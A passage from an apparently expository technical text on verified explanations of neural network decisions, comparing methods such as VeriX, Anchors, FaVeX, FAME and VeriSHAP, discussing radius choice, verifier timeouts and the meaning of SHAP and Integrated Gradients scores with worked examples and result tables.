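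| Method | Digits (784 pixels, radius 5%) | Signs (1,024 pixels, radius 0.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| VeriX, least sensitive pixels first | 181 pixels, 175 seconds | 357 pixels, 854 seconds |
| VeriX, random order | 294 pixels, 157 seconds | 384 pixels, 814 seconds |
| Anchors | 495 pixels, 13 seconds | 558 pixels, 26 seconds |
| LIME | 433 pixels, 9 seconds | 453 pixels, 8 seconds |

The radii in the table apply only to VeriX, and are fractions of the full brightness range.

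VeriX measures a pixel's sensitivity by deleting or inverting it and recording how much the network's confidence changes, then tries to free the least sensitive pixels first. Freeing these pixels barely affects the output, so the algorithm can free many of them before it reaches the ones that matter. This order made explanations 39% smaller than a random order did for digits, but only 7% smaller for signs.

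The order in which the algorithm tries pixels also affects which ones end up in the explanation. When Ignatiev and colleagues worked from the top left corner of a digit to the bottom right, their algorithm freed the top of the image and kept the bottom. They concede that this explanation is logically correct but gives a user no reasonable hint of why the network chose that digit. Trying the pixels far from the centre first produced explanations nearer the middle of the image, where most of the information is. The network was the same, so the position of the highlighted pixels depended partly on the search order.

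The pixels VeriX selects are often not the ones a person would choose. For an image of a 2, the explanation includes part of the white stroke but also some of the black background, because the digit might be a 0 or a 3 if certain background pixels were white. The stored counterfactuals make this easier to see. For an image of a 1, Wu and colleagues coloured the pixels according to whether changing them, along with the free pixels, could produce an 8, a 5 or a 2. Unlike a plain highlight, the colours show which other digits each pixel helps to rule out.

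In the third test, a network estimated an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway, using pictures from a camera on the right wing. The explanations followed the centre line and the more distant line, and also included an apparently empty region at the bottom of the picture. Wu and colleagues think the network needs this region to check whether the centre line is there.

They also suggest that, at a radius of 5%, the estimate would remain acceptable under a modest change, such as different brightness in different weather, but the proof does not support this. It covers changes to the pixels outside the explanation while those inside stay fixed, and a change in the weather alters all of them. For the proof to cover weather, the network would have to be robust with every pixel free to vary, and then the explanation would be empty.

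*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) improves on these results with a later version of the system, which ranks each pixel by how low the network's confidence could fall if only that pixel changed within the radius. This ranking suits the task better than deletion because it considers only changes that the proof allows. It made explanations for traffic signs 38% smaller.

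They also cut explanation time for digits by 90%, mostly by testing pixels in batches. If the verifier proves that half the pixels can all vary at once, they don't need separate tests; if it fails, the algorithm splits the batch and tries again. This gives the same explanation as testing pixels one by one, provided the order is the same. Batching takes only two verifier calls when every pixel can be free, but nearly twice as many as one-by-one testing when none can. The researchers also found that the size of an explanation helps to identify wrong decisions and inputs unlike the training data, so even an explanation too large to read may be useful as a warning.

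### How explanations from Anchors hold up

Anchors makes a weaker claim than VeriX. Shih and colleagues describe an anchor as a probabilistic version of their own explanations, meaning a set of features that very probably keeps the decision the same when the other features vary according to some distribution. The probability that the decision stays the same is the anchor's precision, and the probability that the anchor applies to a randomly changed input is its coverage.

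Wu and colleagues computed anchors for 100 digits and 100 signs, then replaced the background of each with other images from the same data set. An anchor passed if the decision never changed.

| Changes per image | Digits: anchors that held | Signs: anchors that held |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85 of 100 | 72 of 100 |
| 100 | 52 of 100 | 23 of 100 |
| 500 | 40 of 100 | 16 of 100 |
| 1,000 | 37 of 100 | 15 of 100 |

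Rejecting an anchor for a single failure in 1,000 changes is a strict test, because an anchor that holds for 99.9% of changes has only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 independent ones. But rare exceptions cannot explain most of these failures, because the anchors for 48 of the digits and 77 of the signs had already failed by the hundredth change.

The paper correctly lists VeriX as 100% robust in the same table, but the comparison is not like for like. VeriX guarantees its explanations against changes of 5% or 0.5% per pixel, whereas the anchors were tested on entirely new backgrounds. Wu and colleagues do not report how robust VeriX's explanations are to new backgrounds, and its proofs do not cover them.

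La Malfa and colleagues ran a fairer test on text. They computed anchors for film reviews and tweets, then used a verifier to check whether each anchor was sufficient when the remaining words could be replaced with similar ones. These changes were small compared with those that Anchors itself uses, so precise anchors should have done well. For one type of network, the anchors for film reviews had an average precision of 0.996, but only 12.5% were provably sufficient. For a convolutional network, the average precision was 0.995, but none of the anchors were provably sufficient.

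Precision and proof can disagree this much because precision averages over sampled changes, while a single bad change anywhere defeats a proof. However, to make verification faster, La Malfa and colleagues drew a box around the numerical codes of the similar words and allowed every point inside it. Most of those points don't correspond to actual words, so some of the anchors may have failed only on texts that nobody could write.

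When an anchor is insufficient, La Malfa and colleagues keep its words and add the fewest others that make the set provably sufficient, so the result stays close to the original. The anchor is a quick guess, and the proof takes longer. Sampling alone could at best certify, with a stated level of confidence, that failures are rare.

### Choosing the radius

An explanation means little unless its radius is stated. For one image of a 0, Wu and colleagues found that more and more pixels became irrelevant as they reduced the radius from 100% to 5%, and at 1% every pixel was irrelevant. They suggest showing this progression as a colour map and letting the user pick a radius. This is honest about how much the explanation depends on the radius, but it leaves users with a difficult choice that they are poorly equipped to make.

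The three-input network shows how much depends on that choice. These are all the minimal sufficient sets for the acceptance of (1, 1, 1):

| Radius | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|
| below 0.318 | the empty set |
| 0.32 to 0.34 | {x1}, {x2} and {x3} |
| 0.35 to 0.58 | {x1} and {x2} |
| 0.59 to 0.69 | {x1, x2}, {x1, x3} and {x2, x3} |
| 0.7 and above | {x1, x2} |

At a radius of 0.33, {x3} is a valid explanation, although x3 is irrelevant to this decision when changes are unlimited. The network still accepts if x1 and x2 both drop by 0.33, but only barely, with a score of 0.54, and it no longer accepts if all three features drop by that much. Fixing any one of the three preserves the decision. If the deletion algorithm processes the features in the order x1, x2, x3, it returns {x3}, and a reader who took that as the reason for the acceptance would be badly misled.

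Huang and Marques-Silva offer a more careful reading, in which such a set is a sufficient reason for the network not to have an adversarial example within a given radius. These features must stay fixed for the decision to be safe from small changes, but they may be quite different from what produced the decision. Huang and Marques-Silva also state that the number of these explanations never falls as the radius grows, but the table contradicts this, with three explanations at radius 0.6 and only one at 1. They actually prove that a larger radius never removes a set of features whose change can alter the decision.

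A specification should therefore base the radius on something outside the explanation method, such as a sensor's measured error, and fix it before anyone sees the results. The radius of 0.5% for traffic signs would be hard to justify this way. It is little more than one step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The guarantee is that the network will make the same decision if 357 pixels stay exactly the same and the others change by an amount nobody could see.

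The same difficulty arises when the explanation is empty. Wu and colleagues do not count an empty set as a valid explanation and recommend a larger radius. For safety, an empty set is the best possible result, because it means that no change within the radius can alter the decision, but it doesn't explain why the network decided as it did. Raising the radius only until the first feature appears is a poor way to find that explanation, because for this network that radius gives {x3}. It is better to report the robustness proof as it stands and compute a separate explanation at a radius large enough for the user's question.

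### Several correct answers

Even at a fixed radius, one decision can have many minimal sufficient sets. Shih and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the party of members of the US Congress from 16 votes. For one Republican, they found 30 explanations, the two shortest with nine votes each. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks on the same data and got four different explanations for the same politician, each with three to five votes. An organisation that reports only one set could therefore choose whichever looks best.

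Choosing which reason to report can also hide a dangerous rule, as when a hospital reports age and not asthma as the reason for a low rating. La Malfa and colleagues have a test for features that should play no part in a decision. It holds all the other features fixed and checks whether changing the suspect ones can alter the outcome. They used it to show that some film-review decisions depended on people's names. But it would miss the asthma rule in a young patient, whose age guarantees the low rating with or without asthma.

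A decision can have several minimal sufficient sets, and the most direct response is to list them all. The algorithms for this rely on the fact that every sufficient set shares at least one feature with every set of features whose change can alter the decision. In the three-input network at radius 0.4, x1 and x2 must both fall before the network can reject, so every sufficient set contains x1 or x2, and the minimal ones are {x1} and {x2}. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that this relationship still holds when changes are limited. However, the list can be very long, and finding each new set takes more calls to the verifier.

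A long list of sufficient sets also needs a summary. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) joins all the sets with "or" and calls the result the complete reason. For an applicant named Greg, the complete reason is that he passed the entrance exam and either had applied before or had work experience, which covers two minimal sets. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) instead turns the list into importance scores. Scores are shorter, but they don't show which features are enough together, which is what the verifier proved. The complete reason keeps that information, so it is the better summary when it is short enough to read.

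### Inputs that could never occur

The verifier moves every free feature independently, but real features often depend on each other. Suppose x1 is the lowest monthly balance in an applicant's bank account and x2 is the average balance, both on the same scale, so x2 can't be below x1. At a radius of 1, the deletion algorithm keeps x2 in the explanation because the network rejects (1, 0, 1), an applicant who could not exist. If the verifier considered only possible applicants, fixing x1 at 1 would force x2 to be 1 as well, and {x1} would be sufficient.

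*Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) develops this idea and concludes that using such constraints can remove redundant features, though it may make the computation harder. The proof also then depends on the constraints. If a faulty data feed delivers an average below the lowest balance, {x1} no longer guarantees the decision, but {x1, x2} still does. A specification that uses constraints therefore needs a check that rejects inputs that violate them.

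Constraints work for bank balances because someone can write them down, but no one has a formula for which grids of pixels are photographs. Wu and colleagues suggest that a suitable radius will keep the counterfactuals within the range of real data. A small radius does not ensure this, because a verifier can still change neighbouring pixels in opposite directions and produce a pattern that no camera would record. Whether this matters depends on where the changes come from. If the only threat is sensor noise, the explanation may include a pixel because of an image that will never occur. If an attacker can alter the image file, such patterns are possible and the proof should cover them.

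## What to do when the proof does not finish

When a verifier leaves features undecided, nobody can guarantee that the explanation is minimal, so the people who need it have to decide what to accept instead.

### Why verifiers run out of time

Most complete verifiers work by branch-and-bound. For a region of inputs, the verifier calculates a lower bound on the margin, which is the winning label's score minus the highest score of any other label. A positive bound completes the proof. Otherwise, the decision may change somewhere in the region, or the bound may just be too loose. The verifier searches for a counterexample. If it finds none, it picks a ReLU unit that could be either on or off in the region and handles the two cases separately. The unit is linear in each case, so the bounds get tighter. But each case may need splitting again, and splitting on 20 units can produce over a million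 cases. Verifiers therefore have a time limit, after which they return "inconclusive". *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* uses a limit of 60 or 300 seconds per query.

Because the deletion algorithm keeps every undecided feature, timeouts make the explanation larger and less informative. The same paper tested a convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLU units on handwritten digits, at a radius of 25% of the brightness range. The explanations averaged 452 of the 784 pixels, all kept only because the verifier had failed to settle them, without finding a counterexample for any. Such an explanation also depends on the computer, since a faster machine settles more queries in 60 seconds. Anyone who submits one as evidence should record the verifier, time limit, hardware and radius.

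Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder still. It requires deciding whether there is a set of at most B features such that, for every allowed change to the others, the decision stays the same. Questions of this form, "there is" followed by "for every", make up the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. For general networks the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, meaning at least as hard as anything in that class. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* points out that, under standard assumptions, finding the set would take exponentially many queries in the worst case, even if the verifier answered each one instantly.

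### Reporting what is undecided

The most honest response is to report which features the verifier could not decide. FaVeX, the algorithm in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, sorts features into those proved irrelevant, those shown to matter by a counterexample, and those left undecided. After a timeout, FaVeX lets the undecided feature vary in all later queries, whereas the deletion algorithm keeps it fixed.

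The paper's example is a small network for breast cancer records with nine features, at a radius of 0.6. Both procedures test the features in order:

| Feature | Undecided features stay fixed | Undecided features may vary |
|---|---|---|
| x1 to x5 | proved irrelevant | proved irrelevant |
| x6 | counterexample found | counterexample found |
| x7 | undecided | undecided |
| x8 | proved irrelevant | counterexample found |
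| x9 | undecided | counterexample found |

The usual explanation is {x6, x7, x9}, but it does not indicate that only x6 is backed by a counterexample. FaVeX returns the larger set {x6, x7, x8, x9} and marks only x7 as doubtful. Both sets are provably sufficient.

The counterexample for feature x8 may also depend on a change in x7. If a better verifier later proves that x7 is irrelevant, x8 belongs in the explanation, but if x7 matters, fixing it makes x8 unnecessary, as the middle column shows. So "shown to matter" means that a feature matters as long as the undecided features are free, which is a weaker claim than saying it belongs to a minimal set.

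On the 230,000-unit architecture the change made a large difference. These are averages over three images of each kind:

| Images and procedure | Shown to matter | Undecided | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, undecided features fixed | 0 | 452 | 14,318 |
| Digits, undecided features free | 207 | 249 | 4,447 |
| Small colour photographs, undecided features fixed | 0 | 731 | 25,487 |
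| Small colour photographs, undecided features free | 467 | 266 | 6,533 |

Freeing the undecided features makes the second procedure faster as well as more informative, because the search for counterexamples has more room and a query ends as soon as it finds one. For digits, the pixels with counterexamples can outline a recognisable change to the digit, which the full set of 452 pixels does not. For photographs, 467 pixels are still too many to read. Three images are a very small sample, and more than an hour per digit is too slow for any system that has to explain decisions as it makes them.

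After the first undecided feature, every later proof has to cover a region that includes the one on which the verifier failed, so few later features are likely to be proved irrelevant. FaVeX therefore needs to test the most promising features first. With a good order, its explanations were less than 3% larger than the usual ones.

### Getting more answers from the same verifier

Some of the time is spent repeating work the verifier has already done. VeriX+, the later version of VeriX by Wu and colleagues, uses fewer queries by testing pixels in batches. It also compares the current label with the most likely alternatives first, because if the check fails for one of them, the query is settled. Another search method, adapted from the QuickXplain algorithm, tends to find smaller explanations but takes longer.

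FaVeX starts with batches too, but switches to single features once the verifier has failed on a batch of one, because further runs of irrelevant features are then unlikely. It saves the list of splits from one query and starts the next query from that list. When it searches for a counterexample, it starts at the input that came closest to changing the previous decision and varies only the newly freed feature.

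On small networks, these savings are large and do not weaken the guarantee. For a traffic-sign network with two hidden layers of 50 units, one-by-one testing took 688 seconds per image, batches took 477, and FaVeX took 30, with explanations of nearly the same size. FaVeX's largest speedups over batches alone were about 13-fold for networks with layers of 10 units and 16-fold for layers of 50.

The gains shrink on the 230,000-unit network. On digits, testing features in batches took 9,165 seconds, against 7,980 for testing them one by one, because most batches failed. Reusing splits saved almost no time, because with so many units, a split that helped one query is unlikely to help the next. Most of the reduction to 4,447 seconds came from the targeted search for counterexamples. On photographs, the full FaVeX method was only 5% faster than testing features one by one. These improvements are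 useful, but they do not remove the exponential growth that causes timeouts.

### Settling for looser bounds

*FAME* avoids most of the computation by leaving out the splitting. It bounds the network's output with linear functions, which limit how much varying each feature can reduce the margin. The three-input network accepts (1, 1, 1) with a margin of 0.7. At a radius of 0.4, the limits are 0.4 for x1, 0.4 for x2 and 0.08 for x3. The method can free x3 and x1 together because their total, 0.48, is within the margin, but adding x2 would bring the total to 0.88, which exceeds it. The explanation is therefore {x2}, one of the two that the deletion algorithm can find, and finding it this way took only addition.

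x1 and x2 each look safe to free when tested separately, so their effects must be added to check whether both can be freed together. With several rival labels, each label sets its own limit on the total effect, and choosing the largest set of features that stays within every limit is a version of the knapsack problem. *FAME* uses a greedy rule that repeatedly picks the feature with the smallest effect. In one round, this rule came within about nine features of the exact optimum on average and was around ten times faster than computing that optimum.

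The calculated worst-case effect of each feature is exact in this example because the ReLU unit stays on throughout the region. In deep networks the linear bounds are loose, so the method overestimates these effects and frees too few features. To tighten the bounds, *FAME* limits how many features can change at once, frees a batch no larger than that limit, and recalculates the bounds for the remaining features. On a convolutional digit network, repeating these steps reduced the average explanation from 190 pixels to 122.

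The result is minimal only relative to these bounds, so a tighter verifier might still remove features. The paper estimates the gap by attacking the network with one more feature left free. If the attack changes the decision, that feature has to stay. In the worst case, the explanations could have contained up to 44 unnecessary pixels on average for a fully connected digit network and 104 for the convolutional one. A final run of VeriX+ removed fewer than one pixel for the first network and about nine for the second, so for these networks the quick explanations were much closer to minimal than the worst case.

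The quick method can also produce the smaller explanation. For a convolutional traffic-sign network, it took 7 seconds and kept 322 pixels, while VeriX+ alone took 185 seconds and kept 338. VeriX+ had found one of the larger minimal sets. For a fully connected traffic-sign network, the quick method kept more pixels than VeriX+ alone, 333 against 313.

The harder test used a small residual network (one with connections that skip layers) on colour photographs of 1,024 pixels. Exact methods timed out or ran out of memory. A single round of the quick method freed fewer than six pixels, and the repeated version took about 32 minutes per image. The paper gives two averages for the pixels freed, 476 after the repeated rounds and 241 for the full procedure, and does not reconcile them. On either figure, more than half of the image stays in the explanation. Measuring how much larger this explanation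 is than a minimal one requires the exact verifier, which had already failed, so this quality check is unavailable for the networks on which people would most want to use the method.

### Choosing a model built to be explained

Where the developers can still choose the network, they can choose one that makes the proofs easy. A neural additive model computes its score as

f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

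where b is a constant and each fᵢ is a small network that takes a single feature. The three-input network is not of this kind. Starting from (1, 1, 1), lowering x1 to 0 takes 1 off the score, and so does lowering x2 to 0, but lowering both also takes off only 1, because the ReLU stops at 0.

In an additive model, the losses add up. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) use this in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* to find the smallest sufficient set. Their algorithm works out how far each feature alone could lower the score within the radius, then frees as many features as possible, starting with the smallest loss. No other choice can free more, since swapping a freed feature for one with a larger loss never helps. The verifier needs only enough precision to rank the features and can process the small networks in parallel. The number of queries to the full model then grows with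 the logarithm of the number of features.

They compared this with the deletion algorithm, using two feature orders. The table lists the average number of features per explanation and the average time.

| Data | Smallest set | Deletion, listed order | Deletion, sensitivity order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 in 36 s | 16.6 in 635 s | 16.3 in 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 in 133 s | 12.4 in 474 s | 3.8 in 408 s |
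| Home-equity loans | 5.6 in 318 s | 15.6 in 146 s | 9.5 in 250 s |

For home-equity loans, the new algorithm was slower, but an explanation with six features is much easier to give an applicant than one with sixteen.

Additive models have a reputation for being readable without a proof because anyone can plot each fᵢ, but a narrow dip between two sample points is enough to make an explanation wrong. Bassan and colleagues tested how safe sampling is by replacing each proof with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. The explanations were smaller and took only a few seconds, but the verifier confirmed only 31% of them for the credit data and 25% for the loan data.

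An additive model cannot represent interactions between features, such as a large debt being dangerous only when income is low. The obvious compromise is to add small networks that take two or three features each, but *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* proves that finding the smallest set is then Σ₂ᵖ-hard again, even if no part of the model takes more than a fixed number of features.

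The same paper identifies two ways around this result. One is to keep the interactions sparse, so that the features fall into small groups with no interaction between groups. The algorithm can then treat each group as a unit and still find the smallest set. On each of nine tabular data sets, it found smaller explanations on average than both versions of the deletion algorithm. For one set of German credit records, it kept 31% of the features and took less than four minutes, while the deletion algorithms kept 66% and 55% and took 27 minutes or more.

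If the groups overlap too much for that, the alternative is to use a stricter test for the explanation. Suppose two parts of a model share the feature x2. When x2 is 0 they contribute −2 and 3, and when it is 1 they contribute 3 and −2, so the total is always 1 and x2 is irrelevant. The stricter test lets x2 take a different value in each part. If it is 0 in the first part and 1 in the second, the total is −4, so x2 has to stay in the explanation. Any set that passes this test is sufficient, but it may contain features that the decision does not need. For COMPAS, a data set about reoffending, the stricter explanations kept 51% of the features on average, compared with 40% for the better deletion order, but took 26 seconds instead of half an hour.

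All these results are for tabular data, and the choice has to come before training. An organisation that already relies on an ordinary network would have to replace it, retest the new model and accept any loss of accuracy.

### Asking about one dangerous alternative

Proofs also take less computation when the question is narrower. Misreading a "stop" sign as "60 km/h" is far more dangerous than misreading it as "no passing", but VeriX treats both errors alike, and its explanation depends mainly on whichever wrong label is easiest to reach. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) let the user specify the dangerous label.

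The ViTaX system ranks the features by how strongly each affects the dangerous label's score. It then finds the longest run of features, starting from the top of the ranking, that can all vary at once by up to ε without the dangerous label's score reaching the current label's. For a digit, binary search finds this run in about ten queries, while the deletion algorithm needs 784. On digits, ViTaX averaged 12 seconds and VeriX averaged 700. On traffic signs, the times were 47 and 1,536 seconds.

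ViTaX guarantees the decision when the listed features vary and the others stay fixed, whereas a sufficient set guarantees it when the listed features stay fixed and the others vary. At a radius of 0.4, ViTaX could list x1 for the acceptance of (1, 1, 1), because the network still accepts if x1 alone drops by 0.4 but not if x2 drops too. At the same radius, {x1} is also a minimal sufficient set, because the network accepts as long as x1 does not change. Highlighting x1 could therefore indicate either guarantee, so the caption has to identify which one applies.

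List length is misleading for the same reason. A long ViTaX list means many sensitive features can change safely, and an empty one means the decision is fragile. Wang and colleagues nevertheless present their shorter lists, 121 pixels against 472 for VeriX on digits, as more concise. The proof also does not rule out that the changes could produce a third label.

Someone who wants the usual guarantee could instead require only that the fixed features in a sufficient set rule out "60 km/h". VeriX+ already compares the current label with each rival label separately, so keeping only one rival would remove most of those comparisons from a successful proof.

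### How large a network the proofs can reach

Depth has been a particular obstacle, since every layer adds units that the verifier may have to split. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, reached 14 layers of 50 units, with 3,072 inputs and a limit of 10 to 15 minutes per image. They avoid splits by fixing many or all of the units in the state they have for the input, on or off, and making this a condition of the explanation. The result is a formula. For (1, 1, 1) it could be

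x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 + x2 + 0.2·x3 > 1.5.

The first condition keeps the ReLU on, and the second then guarantees acceptance. Under the formula, a high x1 can make up for a lower x2, a trade-off that no list of fixed features can express. But for image networks, the formulas can take up megabytes, and people need another program to turn them into a picture. The fastest variant usually produced explanations that did not generalise beyond the original input.

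The 230,000-unit network explained with FaVeX is wider and much larger, with 17.2 million parameters, though it has only seven layers. It takes colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, which gives 3,072 inputs. Wang and colleagues reached 6,084 inputs by enlarging images of digits, but with a simple network. Their largest network had about 694,000 parameters, and they tested it on ten images with a different solver, CP-Star. Anyone relying on that result should first check whether CP-Star gives a proof or an estimate.

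Deployed systems are often far larger. One frame of full-HD video contains about 6.2 million numbers, some 2,000 times as many as each image FaVeX handled, and large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, more than 10,000 times as many as the network FaVeX handled. That network's developers had also trained it specifically to make robustness proofs easier, which few developers of deployed networks do, and *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* covers only feedforward ReLU networks. A lender whose additive model takes a few dozen columns can have a provable explanation within minutes, but for a car's camera or a language model, people still have to use methods that estimate which features mattered.

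## Computing importance scores and testing what they show

Feature attribution methods compute importance scores without a verifier. They run the network on changed versions of the input, or measure how steeply the output changes with each feature, and return one number per feature. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) lists SHAP, Integrated Gradients and LIME as the most widely used methods.

### Three ways to compute a score

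SHAP applies Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s as a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and they divide the difference between the output for the input x and the output for a baseline b. Let v(S) be the output when the features in a set S keep their values from x and all the others take their values from b. In a network with n features, the score of feature i is

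φᵢ = Σ [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The last bracket is what feature i adds when it joins S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when all n features join in random order. A SHAP value is therefore the amount a feature adds on average, over all possible orders.

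The three-input network computes g = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.2·x3 and accepts when g exceeds 0.5. Take the input (1, 1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0, 0). If x1 joins before x2, it adds nothing, because the ReLU stays at 0. If it joins after x2, it adds 1. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so x1 scores 0.5, and so does x2. x3 adds 0.2 whenever it joins, so it scores 0.2. The three scores add up to the output of 1.2.

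Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up how steeply the output responds to each feature along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂xᵢ( b + t·(x − b) ) dt.

Here t goes from 0 at the baseline, (0, 0, 0), to 1 at the input, (1, 1, 1). All three features equal t on the line between them, so the ReLU is off until t = 0.5 and on after that. The slope for x1 is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second, so x1 scores 0.5, as does x2. The slope for x3 is 0.2 all the way, so the scores are again 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2.

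Integrated Gradients and SHAP don't always agree. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues cite the function that returns the smaller of two numbers as an example in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020). For the input (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to the first number, because that number is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. SHAP gives each number 0.5, because neither adds anything to the output without the other.

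LIME generates many random variations of the input, runs the network on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to variations closer to the input. The coefficients of the formula are the scores, and they depend on how wide a range of variations the user chooses. If every variation lies close to (1, 1, 1), the ReLU stays on and the scores are 1, 1 and 0.2. If the variations range more widely, the ReLU is off for some of them and the first two scores are lower.

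SHAP and Integrated Gradients depend on the baseline in a similar way. With a baseline of (0, 1, 0), x2 already equals its value in the input, so both methods give x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0. In effect, the scores explain why this input got a different result from the baseline. If a lender used an average successful applicant as the baseline instead of an average applicant, the main reason given for a refusal might change. SHAP programs usually average over a sample of real inputs, which someone still has to choose.

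Other choices matter less than the number of competing methods suggests. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) consider all methods that follow three common rules. The scores must add up to g(x) − g(b) (completeness), a feature that never affects the output must score 0, and the scores for the sum of two functions must be the sums of their scores (linearity). For smooth functions, they prove that any such method returns the slope times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. Under a mild continuity condition on the method, the function's curvature limits that remainder. A linear function has no curvature, so all these methods agree on it. In the three-input network, slope times distance gives 1, 1 and 0.2, which add up to 2.2 instead of 1.2, and the difference comes entirely from the bend in the ReLU.

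### What a score of 0.2 for x3 means

For the input (1, 1, 1), the feature x3 scores 0.2 but is not in {x1, x2}, the only minimal sufficient set when the other features may take any value. Both results are correct, because the scores divide up the output of 1.2, while the set contains only the features needed to guarantee the decision.

For the input (0.7, 0.7, 1), the network outputs 0.6, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients give each feature 0.2. x3 has the same score as before, but this time the network would reject the input without it. So a reader can't tell from a score of 0.2 whether x3 determined the decision or had no effect on it. One remedy is to apply SHAP to the decision itself, counting an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0. The scores are then 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for the first input and one third each for the second.

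This remedy removes only part of the difference, because SHAP still averages over altered inputs that the network never received. Camburu and colleagues illustrate this with the imaginary film-review program that looks for "very good" first, then "nice", then "good". For "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", it finds "very good" and returns 0.9 without looking for "nice". SHAP gives "good" 0.417, "nice" 0.367 and "very" 0.116. "Nice" scores higher than "very" because it would determine the rating in many of the altered reviews.

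Removing words can also create effects that the original text didn't have. Another of their programs rates only the smell of a beer and attaches each opinion word to the nearest aspect. For "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", it returns −0.3 because of "peculiar". But SHAP gives "Tastes" a score of 0.26, twice the size of the −0.13 for "peculiar". This is because removing "Tastes" attaches "horrible" to the smell and lowers the rating to −1, so SHAP credits "Tastes" with preventing that drop.

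Camburu and colleagues suggest that users may learn more from both kinds of explanation than from either alone. In the three-input network, the sufficient set shows that x1 and x2 guarantee the acceptance, and the scores show that x3 also raised the output.

### Checking the number itself

The SHAP formula for one feature has 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms, which is about half a million for 20 features and more than 10¹⁷ for 60. Computing SHAP values exactly for neural networks is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem in #P, a class of counting problems such as how many combinations of yes-or-no inputs a network accepts. Counting solutions is at least as hard as the NP question of whether one exists. Most programs therefore estimate SHAP values from a sample of the sets of features.

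Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, use the techniques of neural network verifiers to calculate exact values, or proven limits on them. Their algorithm, VeriSHAP, finds the score of feature i as follows:

1. Put all the sets that do not contain i into one group.
2. Use a verifier's bounds to calculate the least and the most that i could add to any set in the group.
3. Multiply both numbers by the group's total weight in the SHAP formula, and add up the results over all groups. The true score lies between the two totals.
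4. If the totals are too far apart, pick a group and another feature j. Split the group into the sets that contain j and those that don't, and go back to step 2.

The weight of a group takes almost no time to compute. If its sets all contain r particular features and all lack q others, the weight is r!·q!/(r + q + 1)!.

For x1 in the three-input network, the algorithm starts with one group, in which x1 could add anything from 0 to 1, and then splits it on x2. x1 always adds 0 in the sets without x2 and 1 in the sets with it. Each group has a weight of 1/2, so the score is exactly 0.5, and the algorithm doesn't need to split on x3. It can stop early whenever the network is linear within each group. In the worst case, it has to split until every group holds a single set, and the running time grows exponentially.

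With up to 20 features, working through every set of features was faster than VeriSHAP. On a German credit dataset, it took 9 seconds and VeriSHAP took 20. Beyond 20 features, this simple method ran out of memory, while VeriSHAP still found exact scores for 25 features in about five minutes. With 60 features, VeriSHAP took 13 seconds to calculate every score to within 10% of the network's output, but could not reach 1% in ten minutes. In the three-input example, a 10% margin would be 0.12 either way. That would be enough to prove that x1 matters more than x3, and readers of an explanation often need only this kind of comparison.

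The number of features is only a rough guide to the difficulty. VeriSHAP found no useful limits on the scores for three data sets with fewer than 60 features. But it computed exact scores for a convolutional digit network in 34 seconds when Boetius and colleagues divided the image into an 8 × 8 grid and treated each square as one feature. It was this fast, despite there being more than 10¹⁹ sets of squares, because the algorithm could show that the output was constant over large groups of sets. The difficulty also depends on the type of network. On one data set, exact scores took 25 seconds for a ReLU network and 670 seconds for a network that used the smooth function tanh instead.

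Exact scores also let researchers measure how accurate the usual estimates are. Boetius and colleagues ran two estimators, the popular KernelSHAP and the newer TreeMSR, with larger and larger samples until they ran out of memory. Neither reached VeriSHAP's accuracy. A single estimate takes far less time, but the user can't tell how wrong it might be. Repeating KernelSHAP 100 times to gauge its error took 346 seconds on a data set for which the exact scores took 25. A third estimator, LeverageSHAP, was more accurate than KernelSHAP, and TreeMSR's accuracy varied widely between data sets. A lender with 20 columns of data has little reason to rely on estimates, and one with 40 could at least try to compute proven limits on the scores it reports.

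These guarantees cover only the arithmetic. VeriSHAP can prove that x1 scores 0.5 against the baseline (0, 0, 0) and 1 against (0, 1, 0), but not which baseline is right. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge the criticisms of SHAP and do not defend its axioms.

### Checking what follows from the number

A correct score can still fail to support the conclusion drawn from it. Bilodeau and colleagues proved an impossibility theorem, posted in 2022 and published in 2024, about complete and linear scores, such as those from SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The theorem assumes that the network could be any member of a rich class of functions, roughly one whose members can have so many bends that their behaviour near the input does not limit their behaviour elsewhere. It shows that no way of reading the scores is then sure to beat guessing about what the network does near the input.

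The earlier pair of one-feature networks had the same score, although one rose near the input and the other fell. Linearity extends the problem to networks with many features. Suppose somebody adds this term to the output of the three-input network:

h = 3·ReLU(x1 − 0.8) − 6·ReLU(x1 − 0.9).

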